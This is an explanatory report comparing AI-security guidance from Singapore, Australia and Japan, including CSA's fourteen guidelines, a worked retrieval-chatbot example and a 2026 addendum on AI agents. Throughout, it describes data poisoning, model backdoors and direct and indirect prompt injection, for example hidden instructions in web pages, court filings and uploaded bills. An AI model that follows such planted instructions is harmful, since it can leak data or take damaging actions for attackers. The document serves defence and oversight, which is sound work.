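# National guidance on securing AI systems in Singapore, Australia and Japan

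## What national guidance on AI security is, and the attacks it addresses

AI security is the protection of AI systems from attack. An attacker may want to make a system give wrong answers, get at the data inside it, copy it or stop it working. Much of the defence is ordinary cybersecurity, since an AI system is software and an attacker can get into it with a stolen password. But a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, which gives attackers two openings that conventional software lacks. They can target the examples, or they can exploit the unexpected ways a trained model may respond to inputs its developers never tried. Since 2023, government bodies in Singapore, Australia and Japan have published guidance for organisations that face both kinds of risk.

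Guidance here means advice that a government body issues and that organisations are free to ignore. If an organisation breaks a law, a regulator or court can penalise it. Most technical standards are voluntary, as guidance is. The main difference is that a standards body agrees on requirements precise enough for someone to check whether a product meets them, and a contract or law can then refer to the standard. In a certification scheme, an assessor examines a product or organisation against fixed criteria and issues a certificate if it passes.

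An assessor would struggle to check compliance with the *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024) from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA). The guidelines tell system owners, meaning the organisations that adopt and run AI systems, to have "appropriate" plans for responding to incidents, but deliberately leave them to decide what is appropriate. CSA considers the uses of AI too varied for one set of prescribed controls (specific measures that lower a risk, such as restricting access). Similarly, the *Guidelines on Technical Measures to Ensure the Security of AI* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), say that organisations should choose reasonable measures for their own circumstances, and are not meant to settle who is responsible for which threat. The word "guidance" can mislead, because it carries weight in some legal settings. *Adversarial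 Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, therefore includes a footnote explaining that its guidance creates neither a legal requirement nor a legal defence.

### The attacks

CSA divides the threats into classical cybersecurity risks and adversarial machine learning, meaning attacks that exploit how a model learns or responds. The boundary between the two varies by document. The UK and US agencies that led the international guidelines of November 2023 defined adversarial machine learning broadly enough to cover hardware, workflows and suppliers. The narrower definition is more useful to a system owner because it identifies the attacks that an existing security team has probably never dealt with.

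*Data poisoning* corrupts the data a model learns from, so that the model later misbehaves. For example, someone who slips mislabelled photographs into an object recogniser's training set can teach it to misidentify the objects they show. In a variant called a backdoor, the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the input, so ordinary testing will miss the backdoor unless a tester happens to include the trigger. MIC points out that attackers can also poison the data used in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents that the system fetches for each question. An attacker who can alter those documents doesn't need access to the model's training.

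Poisoned data often comes from outside, making it a form of *supply-chain compromise*, which is tampering with a component supplied to the victim by someone else. The AI supply chain includes training data, ready-made models, software libraries and the interfaces through which one company's software calls another's. A developer might download a free model whose parameters, the numbers that make up the model, conceal malware that an attacker can later extract and run on the developer's machine. CSA lists this as a supply-chain risk. Model files from unknown sources therefore warrant the same caution as any other untrusted program.

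In an *evasion* attack, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and crafts an input that makes it err. For example, small changes to a stop sign can lead a vision system to classify it as a speed limit sign. Vassilev and colleagues also cite altered images that caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes, and recognition systems that misidentified people wearing glasses in high-security settings.

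Two further attacks work by querying the model. In an *extraction attack*, the attacker queries a model many times and trains a substitute on the answers. A competitor could build a cheap imitation of a paid chatbot this way. According to MIC, the attacker analyses the words the model produces together with their probabilities, so a service that returns those probabilities reveals more than it needs to. Stealing the model file from a server has the same result, but is a conventional security breach. An *inference attack* uses queries to learn about the training data. The best-known form, membership inference, determines whether a particular record was in the training set. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, an attacker who establishes that a neighbour's record was in the training set learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

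*Prompt injection* is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and any fetched documents as a single sequence of text, and cannot reliably tell which instructions to follow. In the direct form, the attacker types the text. For example, a chatbot that refuses to reveal its system prompt may do so when a user asks for a grammatical analysis of it, because the request looks like a different task. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the text in something the model will read later. MIC's example is a web page with a hidden instruction that any AI checking the facts must conclude that the page is true. When an unsuspecting user asks for a fact check, the model reports that the page's false claims are true. In a real attempt reported by the Japanese news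 site IoT OT Security News (2026), a self-represented litigant hid text in court filings to influence AI systems, and a Connecticut judge sanctioned the litigant on 6 August 2026.

The damage from a prompt injection depends on what the model can access. A chatbot with no connections to other systems can embarrass its owner or leak its instructions. If the surrounding system executes database queries that the model writes, the attacker can read, change or delete the records. Vassilev and colleagues accordingly list prompt injection under loss of availability, loss of integrity, breach of privacy and misuse, so it is better understood as a method of attack than as a type of harm.

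*Denial of service* makes a system slow, unavailable or too expensive to run. CSA treats it as a classical risk, a disruption of the cloud services or data centres that an AI tool depends on. MIC describes a more specific attack, in which a prompt demands an enormous amount of processing. For example, an attacker might get a chatbot to call one of its tools repeatedly while the provider pays for each call. This need not involve heavy traffic, so a defence that only counts requests may not detect it. Another version sends so many requests through one access key that the service exhausts its quota with the model's supplier and can't serve other users.

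### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and failures without an attacker

Discussions of "AI security" regularly mix attacks on AI systems, the subject so far, with attacks that use AI as a tool and with AI safety. If a bank runs a chatbot and a stranger's crafted prompt gets it to disclose a customer's balance, the bank has an AI security problem. If a fraudster uses a different chatbot to write convincing emails to the bank's customers, securing the bank's own chatbot will not help. If the bank's chatbot invents an interest rate and a customer relies on it, the harm involves no attacker and is a matter of AI safety.

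This confusion also affects security specialists. A working group of the Japan Network Security Association (JNSA) wrote in *The Basics of AI Security CISOs Should Know* (2026), a paper for chief information security officers, that its own discussions had made no progress because members lacked a settled model of what they were discussing. The group then drew up a map that separates protecting AI, using AI to protect other things, AI safety, misuse of AI, and cyberattacks that AI carries out.

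CSA's statement of scope excludes AI safety and fairness, as well as AI-written malware, disinformation and deepfake scams. It also excludes "cybersecurity risks introduced by AI systems", which is harder to reconcile with the rest of the document because CSA's introduction warns that adopting AI can introduce or worsen risks to an organisation's other systems. CSA presumably means to exclude cases where the AI is the source of the danger and nobody has tampered with it, but the distinction is not always clear.

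The Australian Signals Directorate (2023), in a short introduction to AI for households as well as organisations, did not separate attacks on AI systems from attacks that use AI. It listed data poisoning and crafted inputs alongside scams made with generative AI and the automated search for software vulnerabilities. This is reasonable for a reader who wants to know what could go wrong, but less so for an organisation deciding what to do, because checking the origin of training data and teaching staff to recognise a cloned voice are different jobs, probably for different departments.

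Japan's government defines AI safety to include security, along with fairness, privacy and transparency. MIC reproduces this definition, whereas CSA treats safety as outside its subject. MIC's own guidelines cover only the security part, which means preventing manipulation that leaks confidential information and keeping the system from changing or stopping when it should not. The difference between MIC and CSA is partly one of vocabulary, but safety and security do share tools. For example, training a language model to refuse harmful requests is a safety measure that also makes prompt injection less effective. MIC warns that this training may not be enough, since an attacker will try more cunning inputs than an ordinary user would.

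Some incidents are both attacks on an AI system and attacks that use one, however those categories are defined. For example, an attacker might plant instructions in an email to hijack the AI assistant that reads it, then have the assistant send fraudulent messages to the victim's contacts. Guidance on AI security deals with the first part, the hijacking of the assistant.

### The publishing bodies

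Singapore has the simplest arrangement. According to CSA's *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), the agency was formed in 2015 and belongs to the Prime Minister's Office, although the Ministry of Digital Development and Information manages it. It oversees national cybersecurity functions and works with each sector's lead agency to protect critical information infrastructure.

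The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) is an intelligence agency. Its page *What we do* lists two responsibilities, cyber security and foreign signals intelligence, which involves intercepting foreign communications. ASD publishes its advice on chatbots through its Australian Cyber Security Centre, which, as ASD explains in *Strategic objectives*, monitors threats to Australian interests and provides information on them.

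Japan's guidance comes from two publishers, neither of which is a general cybersecurity agency. MIC is a ministry with a wide remit that includes telecommunications. Its work on the subject began with an expert panel, announced in *Holding AI Security Subcommittee* (2025), to study technical measures against threats to AI. MIC published the resulting guidelines on 27 March 2026, in Japanese only. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) brings together several ministries and agencies. It identifies threats to AI and writes guides to evaluating AI systems and to red teaming them, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to test it. MIC expects readers to use its own documents to choose measures and Japan AISI's to check whether those measures work.

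### The joint guidelines of November 2023

All three countries had already endorsed the "Guidelines for secure AI system development". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led the work on the guidelines with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA (2023) announced them on 26 November 2023, and the NCSC did so a day later. According to CSA's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), 23 agencies from 18 countries endorsed them.

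The NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* lists ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre and Singapore's CSA among the signatories. The Japanese signatories were NISC, the national cybersecurity centre at the time, and the Cabinet Office's secretariat for science and technology policy. MIC and Japan AISI, which now write the detailed Japanese advice, did not sign, and Japan AISI did not yet exist.

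The agencies wrote for "providers", a term that covers companies that train their own models and companies that build products on another company's model. They took a firmer position on responsibility than MIC later did. In the text that Digital Watch reproduces as *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), they argue that customers usually cannot see enough of an AI component to judge its risks, so its supplier should be responsible for the security of those further down the supply chain. A supplier that cannot remove a risk should tell its customers what risk they are accepting and advise them on using the component securely.

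The advice follows the life of a system through four stages:

- **Secure design** starts with training staff and modelling the threats. The agencies ask providers to consider whether the task needs AI at all, to treat models from third parties as untrusted code, and to restrict the actions that an AI component can trigger.
- **Secure development** covers suppliers, records of where data and models came from, and technical debt, the shortcuts that engineers take now and pay for later. The agencies expect a lot of debt in AI because development moves fast and established practices are few.
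- **Secure deployment** covers access controls, plans for incidents and security testing before release. Providers should also compute cryptographic fingerprints of a model's files as soon as training ends, so that anyone using the model can check that nobody has altered it.
- **Secure operation and maintenance** covers logging, monitoring, updates and the sharing of information once the system is in use.

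Australia had published its own introduction three days before the UK launch. Claire W recommended it to readers who wanted something more approachable in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, the UK NCSC's accompanying blog post. This comparison covers Singapore, Australia and Japan, but other countries in the region have also published guidance, including New Zealand and China. New Zealand's NCSC issued *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023) as one of the endorsing agencies, and a Chinese standards committee circulated a draft practice guide on the security of AI applications (2026).

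Singapore built most directly on the 2023 joint text. CSA names it among the sources for its 2024 Guidelines, which keep the sequence from design to maintenance and add a fifth stage for the end of a system's life. The joint text mentioned decommissioning only briefly, under technical debt. CSA added the stage because a model trained on confidential data can still cause a data breach if its owner disposes of it carelessly.

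## Singapore's 2024 Guidelines and Companion Guide

On 15 October 2024, CSA published two documents that it expected to go out of date at different rates. The *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* contain fourteen principles and run to nineteen pages, including a glossary and an annex on threats. The *Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* lists 51 controls from which a system owner can choose. Loh (2025), CSA's lead consultant for AI security, called the principles "evergreen" in *Securing AI systems*, a talk to practitioners in Singapore. Controls go out of date faster. For example, the advice to check where a model came from will probably outlast today's tools for checking it. Having two documents lets CSA replace the tools without changing the advice.

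The word "evergreen" overstates the separation between the Guidelines and the Companion Guide. CSA promises to update both, according to the web page that offers them for download, *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024). Still, CSA wrote the Guidelines in general enough terms that they shouldn't need much updating.

Other governments had already published a good deal of guidance by then, which Loh reviewed in the talk. The joint guidelines of November 2023 gave high-level principles for providers and developers, and the US Department of Homeland Security had published similarly high-level guidance for operators of critical infrastructure. The US National Security Agency's guidance was more specific but mostly covered deployment. CSA chose to write roughly for a hospital or bank that buys an AI system and wants to know what to do at each stage, a reader who would have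 found little help in the earlier documents.

CSA relies on threat catalogues compiled by others. The annex to the Guidelines reproduces the matrix of MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE compiles from real incidents, red-team demonstrations and academic research. The matrix groups techniques by the attacker's goal at that stage of the attack. Reconnaissance, for instance, includes searching for the victim's published research, and impact includes running up the victim's computing bill. The matrix covers conventional techniques such as phishing as well as ones specific to AI.

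Because of this arrangement, the running text of the CSA Guidelines never uses the term "prompt injection". It refers to manipulated or crafted inputs, and the term appears only in the annex, where the matrix lists it under four attacker goals. In Loh's worked example of the Companion Guide, prompt injection is the main threat. Someone who read only the principles could miss the attack that chatbot owners most need to know about.

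### Scope

CSA's Guidelines do not cover AI safety, fairness, transparency, inclusion, cybersecurity risks introduced by AI systems, or the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and scams. CSA adds that some of its recommended actions may overlap with these subjects.

The overlap is larger than that remark implies. Wong Onn Chee, who co-leads the Singapore chapter of OWASP (a volunteer organisation that publishes lists of common software vulnerabilities), spoke at the same meeting as Loh and described a company chatbot that can search the staff's shared files. An intern asks it for a sample financial report based on the latest one approved by the chief financial officer. If the chatbot produces one, confidential figures reach someone who should not see them, without any attack. CSA lists data leakage among the dangers of adopting AI, yet its scope statement arguably excludes this case, since the risk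 comes from the AI system itself. The remedy is to let the chatbot retrieve only documents that the person asking is allowed to open, and it would be the same if the intern were trying to steal the figures. So the exclusions probably matter less for choosing controls than for deciding which incidents a security team has to plan for.

### The four-step risk assessment

CSA recommends a four-step method. First, the system owner assesses the security risks to the AI system, using either an established method or the organisation's existing risk framework. CSA refers readers to two of its guides, one on modelling cyber threats and one on assessing risks to critical information infrastructure, the computer systems that essential services depend on. Second, the owner ranks the risks by level, impact and available resources. Third, the owner selects controls, for example from the Companion Guide,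 and puts them in place across the system's life. Finally, the owner evaluates the residual risk, the risk left once the controls are working, and decides whether to reduce it further or accept it.

According to Loh, an existing enterprise risk framework can cover every step except the third. This makes the method easy to adopt, because a bank already ranks and accepts risks for its other systems. But the method depends heavily on the initial assessment. A risk team that has only dealt with ordinary software will have no entry in its register for membership inference, so it won't select a control for it. The ATLAS matrix is supposed to help with this, but it lists the names of techniques with almost no explanation, so a team new to the subject would have to look most of them up.

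Because the ranking step considers resources alongside risk level and impact, a serious risk that takes many resources to treat can rank below a moderate one that takes few. That may be a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but the serious risk is just as large when the owner evaluates residual risk, and its rank doesn't show whether it is acceptable.

CSA suggests that organisations consider assessing AI systems more often than conventional ones. It reasons that conventional software follows static, programmed rules, while an AI system learns and makes decisions without detailed instructions for each task. This explains why an AI system is hard to assess better than it explains why the assessment goes out of date, since many models stop learning when their training ends and their parameters then stay fixed unless someone changes them.

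Loh gave three more specific difficulties. AI developers rely heavily on components from open-source platforms, changes in data can degrade a model's performance, and a model's behaviour can be probabilistic, which makes results hard to predict or repeat. Changes in components and data are good reasons to repeat an assessment. A supplier can replace the model behind a rented chatbot, and a fraud detector trained on last year's transactions will have to process unfamiliar kinds of purchase this year, so the last assessment becomes out of date. Probabilistic behaviour is a reason to trust any single assessment less, because a chatbot that refused a malicious prompt during the test may comply with the same prompt the next day.

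CSA sets no interval for the assessments, but says that continuous monitoring and a strong feedback loop may supplement them. This seems right for changes that arrive without notice, such as a supplier replacing a model, which an annual review might not catch for up to a year.

### The fourteen guidelines

CSA divides its guidelines into five stages, with two guidelines for planning and design, four for development, three for deployment, four for operations and maintenance, and one for the end of life. It expects owners to repeat the first three stages many times because organisations build AI systems iteratively. It also warns that hardening only the model will not protect the system around it.

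*Planning and design.* CSA asks organisations to train everyone involved on the security risks of AI, including senior leaders, because they decide whether to adopt it. The other guideline at this stage is to conduct a risk assessment that covers the whole system and follows relevant industry standards.

For the development stage, the guideline on the supply chain tells owners to assess and monitor its risks throughout the system's life. Suppliers should follow security policies and internationally recognised standards, or the owner should manage the risk some other way. CSA suggests checking code, consulting databases of known vulnerabilities and obtaining a software bill of materials, which lists the components of a piece of software. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the corresponding part of the Companion Guide recommends secure coding, regular vulnerability scans and trusted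 providers to reduce risks that include data poisoning and backdoors in models. A vulnerability scan finds known flaws in software, so it would not detect a backdoor in a model's parameters. Of these measures, choosing a trusted provider is therefore the main protection against backdoors.

When choosing a model, owners should weigh its complexity, how well people can explain and interpret its behaviour, and how sensitive its training data is. This choice can rule out some attacks. For example, a company that wants to sort complaints into six categories could use a large language model or a simpler classifier. The classifier can still make mistakes, and an attacker can still try to evade it, but it won't follow instructions hidden in a complaint, as a large language model might.

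CSA then asks owners to identify, track and protect their AI-related assets, which include prompts, logs and assessments as well as models and data. A security assessment lists a system's weaknesses, so an attacker who obtains one can skip the reconnaissance. The fourth development guideline covers the environment where developers build the system. Poor security there can expose personal data or let an attacker poison the training set or steal the model. The remedies are standard: access controls, logging, separate environments and secure default settings.

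*Deployment.* CSA repeats those remedies for the infrastructure that runs the finished system, and adds firewalls. It asks for plans to respond to incidents, escalate them and repair the damage, and notes that incidents could range from a malfunctioning chatbot to disrupted critical infrastructure. The remaining guideline is to release a system only after "appropriate and effective" security checks. CSA's launch announcement said this stage includes benchmarking and red teaming, but the guideline does not explicitly require either, so an owner who ran a much lighter check could still claim to have followed it.

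*Operations and maintenance.* In the guideline on inputs, CSA says that owners may wish to log the queries and prompts their systems receive, because a third-party provider may not do so for privacy reasons. A company that rents its model and assumes the provider keeps a record might discover after an attack that nobody can reconstruct what the attacker typed. Logs can also expose the personal and confidential information that people type into chatbots, which is presumably why CSA counts logs among the assets to protect.

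Owners should also monitor a system's outputs and behaviour for signs of intrusion, compromise or data drift, in which the data a system receives in use gradually diverges from the data it was trained on. CSA wants monitoring to catch problems "whether caused by adversarial attacks or otherwise". This is one place where security work overlaps with the safety work it excludes. Updating a model or its data can change its behaviour, so owners should consider the risks before each update. Monitoring will miss some problems, so users need a way to report those they find. CSA calls this a vulnerability disclosure process. The term usually refers to reports from security researchers, but CSA's version is open to any user who notices something worrying.

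The end-of-life stage has one guideline, which covers the secure disposal of data and models and refers owners to the relevant industry standards or regulations for how to do it.

CSA says that AI security measures should supplement traditional ones, such as multi-factor authentication and giving each user and program only the access it needs.

### A retrieval chatbot worked through the four steps

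The 51 controls in the Companion Guide average between three and four per guideline. Each has a three-part number giving the stage, the guideline and the control, so 4.1.1 is the first control under the first guideline of the fourth stage. Each control is a brief instruction, and 4.1.1 is to monitor inputs for possible attacks and suspicious activity. Loh showed a tracking table in which the owner marks each control "Yes", "No" or "NA" (not applicable) and describes how the organisation has implemented it. Having both "No" and "NA" is useful because it distinguishes a control that the owner left out from one that does not apply to the system.

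Loh's example is a chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation. The assets are the chatbot's model, which the owner gets by subscription from a cloud provider, and a collection of documents from official websites. The threats are prompt injection, supply-chain compromise and denial of service. Four of the five controls in the tracking table deal with prompt injection, which suggests that this risk ranks highest.

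| Control | Threat | What the owner did |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.2 Use trusted sources for data, models and libraries | Supply-chain compromise | Subscribed to a trusted cloud provider and took documents from official websites |
| 2.2.3 Consider model hardening | Prompt injection | Wrote system prompts that set limits on the chatbot's answers |
| 3.3.2 Benchmark and test models before use | Prompt injection | Ran three kinds of test query before release |
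| 4.1.1 Monitor inputs | Prompt injection | Installed a gateway that detects and filters injection attempts |
| 4.2.2 Ensure human oversight of outputs where viable | Prompt injection that the other controls missed | Had the system manager review logs regularly for odd answers |

The owner limits the rate at which the chatbot accepts requests to protect it against denial of service. This measure is listed on the chatbot's model card, a document that describes a model, its data and its tests. The card also lists the three kinds of test query: standard questions, potentially problematic inputs that may be unrelated to the chatbot's subject, and complex questions within the subject. The problematic inputs are the closest to an attack, but a fixed set of prompts can't show how well the chatbot would withstand someone who adjusts each attempt based on the last answer.

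The system prompt is the weakest entry in the table. Loh's example counts it as model hardening, but it leaves the model unchanged and only adds instructions, which an attacker's prompt may override. The OWASP list that Wong presented at the same meeting warns against using the system prompt as a security control and recommends guardrails that work independently of the language model. The gateway fits that description better, but if it inspects only what users type, it could miss an instruction planted in a document retrieved from one of the official websites. Taking documents only from official sites makes such an instruction unlikely, so the supply-chain control also gives some protection against indirect prompt injection.

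The fourth step deals with the remaining risk, which is an injection that gets past the system prompt and the gateway. In Loh's table, the manager reviews the logs for injections that "somehow successfully circumvented the guardrails". This review happens after the user has received the answer, so it limits how long an attack goes on but cannot prevent the first successful injection. Whether that is acceptable depends on the damage a bad answer could do. The documents come from official websites, so they presumably contain little that is secret, and a leak would matter less than a false answer that looks like government advice. An owner could reasonably accept the risk for questions about library opening hours, but might want a person or a second system to check answers about eligibility for medical treatment before anyone sees them.

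The tracking table would not be enough to settle this, because it records controls but not the risk that remains after each one is applied, so a row of ticks can be mistaken for evidence that the system is safe. To complete the fourth step, the owner has to return to the original list of risks and assess how much the ticked controls have reduced each one.

### The consultation and later revisions

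CSA consulted the public on drafts of both documents from 31 July to 15 September 2024 and published the final versions a month later. It received 28 submissions from AI and technology companies, cybersecurity firms and professional associations. According to CSA, the feedback led to clearer advice and better alignment with international standards. Its announcement gives no examples, so it is hard to tell how much the drafts changed as a result.

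The consultation seems to have refined the documents without altering their design, since the drafts already had several of their basic features. CSA's *Public consultation on securing AI systems* described the draft Companion Guide as "not mandatory or prescriptive". The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, in *CSA seeks comments on draft guidelines and companion guide* (2024), described the draft Guidelines as offering evergreen principles, and Global Compliance News reported that they focused on cybersecurity risks and left out AI safety, fairness and transparency. CSA's summary of the respondents names mostly companies that sell or advise on technology. It doesn't mention hospitals, retailers or other organisations that only use AI, although they are the intended readers. They may have taken part through their associations.

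CSA promised to keep the Companion Guide current, but it is unclear whether the agency has revised it since publication. CSA's web page for the two documents still carries its original date and mentions no revision. Digital Policy Alert's *CSA companion guide on securing AI systems*, an entry in a regulation database, lists only the guide's adoption on 15 October 2024. CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) still described both documents as published in October 2024 when the agency released a separate addendum on AI agents in June 2026.

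However, Werner (2024), *Singapore’s Cyber Security Agency Releases Comprehensive Guides to Enhance AI System Security*, a post on a consultancy's website, has an update dated September 2025 which reports that CSA issued clarifications in May 2025, with more examples on testing a model's resistance to attack and on retraining models securely. None of the CSA pages above mentions this. The agency may have made small changes without announcing them, but a system owner shouldn't rely on the claim without asking CSA. The same update predicted a major revision of the Companion Guide in 2026. The addendum that appeared that year does not replace either document; Rahmat Lim & Partners explain in *CSA publishes addendum to guidelines and companion guide on securing AI systems* that it is a supplement to read alongside them.

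### Whether a catalogue needs a minimum

A system owner could work through the four steps, mark "No" against all 51 controls, accept every residual risk and arguably still claim to have followed CSA's advice, because it sets no clear minimum. Customers therefore learn almost nothing when a supplier says that it follows the Guidelines. The lack of a minimum is also hard on small organisations. A bank's security team can choose sensibly from a long catalogue, but a clinic with one IT manager would probably be better off with a list of five things to do first.

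CSA replies that uses of AI are too diverse for one set of controls to suit them all. This is convincing for controls specific to AI. A filter for prompt injection does nothing for a system that inspects photographs of machine parts, and a limit on requests is of little use to a model that runs once a night on its owner's server. Even two chatbots of the same design can need different protection. Loh's chatbot answers from official websites, so it can show any document to anyone. The chatbot Wong described searches the staff's files, and its most important control is the check on who may see each document. That check isn't among the five controls in Loh's table.

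CSA's second argument is that controls against attacks on AI are still evolving. A minimum standard set in 2024 could have locked in weak ones. For example, a rule that every chatbot must have a protective system prompt would have looked reasonable at the time, and owners might have done no more than that.

Neither argument is a good objection to requiring a few ordinary security measures. CSA says that security for any AI system should build on multi-factor authentication, least privilege and continuous monitoring. These measures are mature, they hardly vary between a chatbot and a fraud detector, and an assessor could check them. CSA could have required them and left the AI-specific controls to the owner's judgement.

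Guidance can also set more detailed requirements if it covers fewer kinds of system. In his survey of other countries' documents, Loh described a Chinese draft as prescriptive. The draft set thresholds and data categories for filtering harmful content, as well as security measures for models, but it applied only to domestic providers of generative AI, while CSA was writing for anyone who runs any AI system. Loh listed technical standards and sector-specific controls as further parts of CSA's work, so the agency seems to accept firmer requirements in documents with a narrower scope than the Guidelines.

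## Singapore's 2026 addendum on AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that edits files. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) wrote its 2024 documents for AI systems of all kinds, from fraud detectors to chatbots, so they also apply to agents. On 17 June 2026, CSA published an addendum specifically for owners of agents. It did so because, in its view, agents' independence and access to tools and data increase the potential impact when something goes wrong.

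For example, if a prompt injection gets past the gateway of Loh's retrieval chatbot, the chatbot gives a bad answer, and the person reading it may notice. If the owner then lets the chatbot update customer records and send emails, the same injection could change a record and email it to a stranger, and the manager who reviews the logs would only find out afterwards.

Owners of agents still follow the four-step risk assessment from 2024. The addendum mainly helps them with identifying the risks and choosing the controls.

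### CSA's model of an agent

CSA takes its model from the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework from GovTech, the agency that builds digital services for Singapore's government. The framework describes an agent by its components, its system design and its capabilities. Components are the parts, such as a language model, its instructions and its tools. System design is how the parts fit together, including what each may access. Capabilities are what the finished agent can do, such as search the web, run code or make a payment.

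An attacker can take advantage of a system's components, its design or its agents' capabilities. A component, such as a tool, might have an ordinary software flaw. The design might let two agents act on each other's messages without checking who sent them. An agent that can run code may run an attacker's code, even if every component works as its developer intended.

CSA also grades systems by autonomy, from level 0 to level 3. A system with little autonomy follows steps that its developers fixed in advance, while a highly autonomous one decides which steps to take and when to change its plan. Autonomy is different from capability. A payroll system that follows the same sequence every month might still be able to move a great deal of money, while a research assistant that chooses its own searches might be unable to change anything outside its own notes. The research assistant is harder to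 predict, but an attacker would probably do more damage with the payroll system.

### Choosing controls by capability

CSA recommends that owners apply baseline controls, then add controls for each capability the agent has. For example, an agent that runs code, unlike one that only summarises reports, needs an isolated environment to run it in, so that a malicious program can't reach the rest of the company's network.

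This helps with the main weakness of the 2024 method, which is that it depends on a risk team that already knows the attacks. A team that has never heard of indirect prompt injection can usually still find out whether an agent reads incoming email, so a list of capabilities gives it somewhere to start. The baseline also comes closer to the minimum that the Companion Guide lacks, although the addendum is voluntary too. In its *Request for Comment Response* (2025), the US security company CrowdStrike welcomed CSA's "capability-centric" approach. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest because it sells security products, but its comment suggests that the approach makes sense to specialists.

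An agent's capabilities can be more dangerous together than separately. For example, an assistant might be able to read a company's private files, open web pages and send emails. The owner might find suitable controls for each capability and still miss that a web page could contain an instruction to find the latest contract and email it to an outside address. This theft requires all three capabilities. To find such combinations, the owner has to look at how data moves through the whole system.

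### Taint tracing

CSA advises owners to map an agent's workflow and look for points where an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. The addendum's method for this is taint tracing, which means following untrusted data through the workflow to find every step it can influence. In practice, an owner could do it as follows:

1. Draw the workflow, showing what each step reads, which tools it uses and where its output goes.
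2. Mark every source of data that an outsider can influence, such as uploaded files, incoming emails and web pages.
3. Mark any step that reads from one of these sources as tainted, and mark its output as tainted too.
4. Do the same for every step that reads the tainted output, and continue until there is nothing new to mark. Databases and the agent's memory belong on the drawing because a later task may read what this one stored.
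5. Look for tainted steps that can do damage, and put controls at those steps or earlier on the path.

Marking a step as tainted means that an attacker who controlled the untrusted source could affect what happens there, whether or not anyone has attacked it.

In conventional software, checking the input is often enough to remove the taint. If a form asks for a date, the program can reject anything that isn't one. Free text is much harder to clean because a filter will miss some of the instructions hidden in it. An owner can get some of the protection of a date check by restricting the model's answer to a narrow format. If a model reads a customer's letter and can only return "complaint" or "enquiry", instructions in the letter can't reach the next step. The customer can still get the model to choose the wrong word, so the answer is safer than the letter but not trustworthy.

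Autonomy affects how useful the drawing is. In a fixed workflow, the owner can trace each path and may find that some steps never touch untrusted data. An agent that chooses its own steps could use any of its tools after reading a malicious web page, so the owner has to treat all of them as tainted. Tracing then gives little help in deciding where to put a filter, but it does give the owner a good reason to remove tools or make the agent ask before using them.

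### The most consequential controls

CSA intends the addendum's controls for use across a system's development lifecycle. The controls that limit what an agent can do matter most, because they still apply after a prompt injection succeeds.

*Limiting agency* starts at the design stage, when the owner decides which tools and how much freedom the agent needs. A travel assistant that finds flights but leaves the booking to an employee can't spend the company's money, whatever prompt an attacker writes. It also saves the employee less time. Companies usually buy agents to save time, so this control is likely to meet more internal resistance than a filter would.

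*Authorisation* determines which data the agent may use, which actions it may take, and on whose behalf. The agent should act with the permissions of the person asking, as should the chatbot in the case of Wong's intern and the confidential figures. Giving the agent one powerful account for every task is the simplest setup, but it recreates the problem in that case. An agent that works overnight with nobody asking needs its own account, with as little access as possible.

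The *secure use of tools* requires the owner to consider what input each tool accepts as well as whether the agent may use it. If a tool runs any database query the model writes, the model can delete a table. The agent may need only a tool that accepts an order number and returns the delivery date, which wouldn't allow that. The narrower tool takes longer to build because developers have to anticipate each kind of request, but ordinary code enforces the limit, so a prompt can't override it.

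*Communication between agents* matters because one agent may treat another's message as a trusted instruction. Suppose an agent that reads customer emails sends requests to an agent that issues refunds. Even when encryption and authentication prove that a request came from the email agent, a malicious email may have led the agent to send it, so the refund agent should still check the request against the order.

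*Human approval* requires a person to approve an agent's action before the agent takes it. It works best for actions that are rare and hard to reverse. An employee who has to approve two hundred routine actions a day will soon stop reading them, and one careless approval is enough for an attack to succeed. The employee also needs reliable information. If the approval screen shows only a summary that the agent wrote, an attacker who has hijacked the agent can influence the summary.

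### A client-onboarding system

CSA illustrates the addendum with coding assistants, automated fraud detection and automated client onboarding, in which a business checks a new customer and opens an account. Onboarding is a good test of taint tracing because the business has to accept documents from strangers.

A hypothetical bank uses language models for most of this work. An applicant fills in a form and uploads a passport scan and a utility bill. One agent extracts the applicant's details. A second searches a sanctions list and recent news for the applicant's name, and a third uses the results to rate the risk. If the rating is low, a final agent opens the account. The system has little autonomy because the sequence is fixed, but it can still open an account for a criminal.

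Untrusted data enters through the uploaded files and the news search. The applicant controls the files and could hide an instruction in white text in the utility bill to rate this customer as low risk. An applicant who expects a news search can also publish a web page that contains both their name and an instruction.

| Step | How an attacker could influence it | Controls that could follow |
|---|---|---|
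| Extract the applicant's details | Hidden text in an uploaded file changes the details or adds an instruction | Give the agent no other tools and accept only short, fixed fields |
| Search the sanctions list | A false spelling of the name produces a clean result | Run the search with ordinary code for every applicant, and compare the name with the passport |
| Search the news | A planted web page contains an instruction | Keep this agent away from customer records and limit the form of its answer |
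| Rate the risk | False details or a planted instruction lowers the rating | Let fixed rules raise a rating that the model has set too low |
| Open the account | A false rating leads to approval | Let the agent prepare the account, and have an employee approve it from the original documents |

Every step is tainted, including the search of the sanctions list. The list may be reliable, but the name the system searches for came from the applicant's files. An owner who marked only the steps that read uploaded documents would miss the search.

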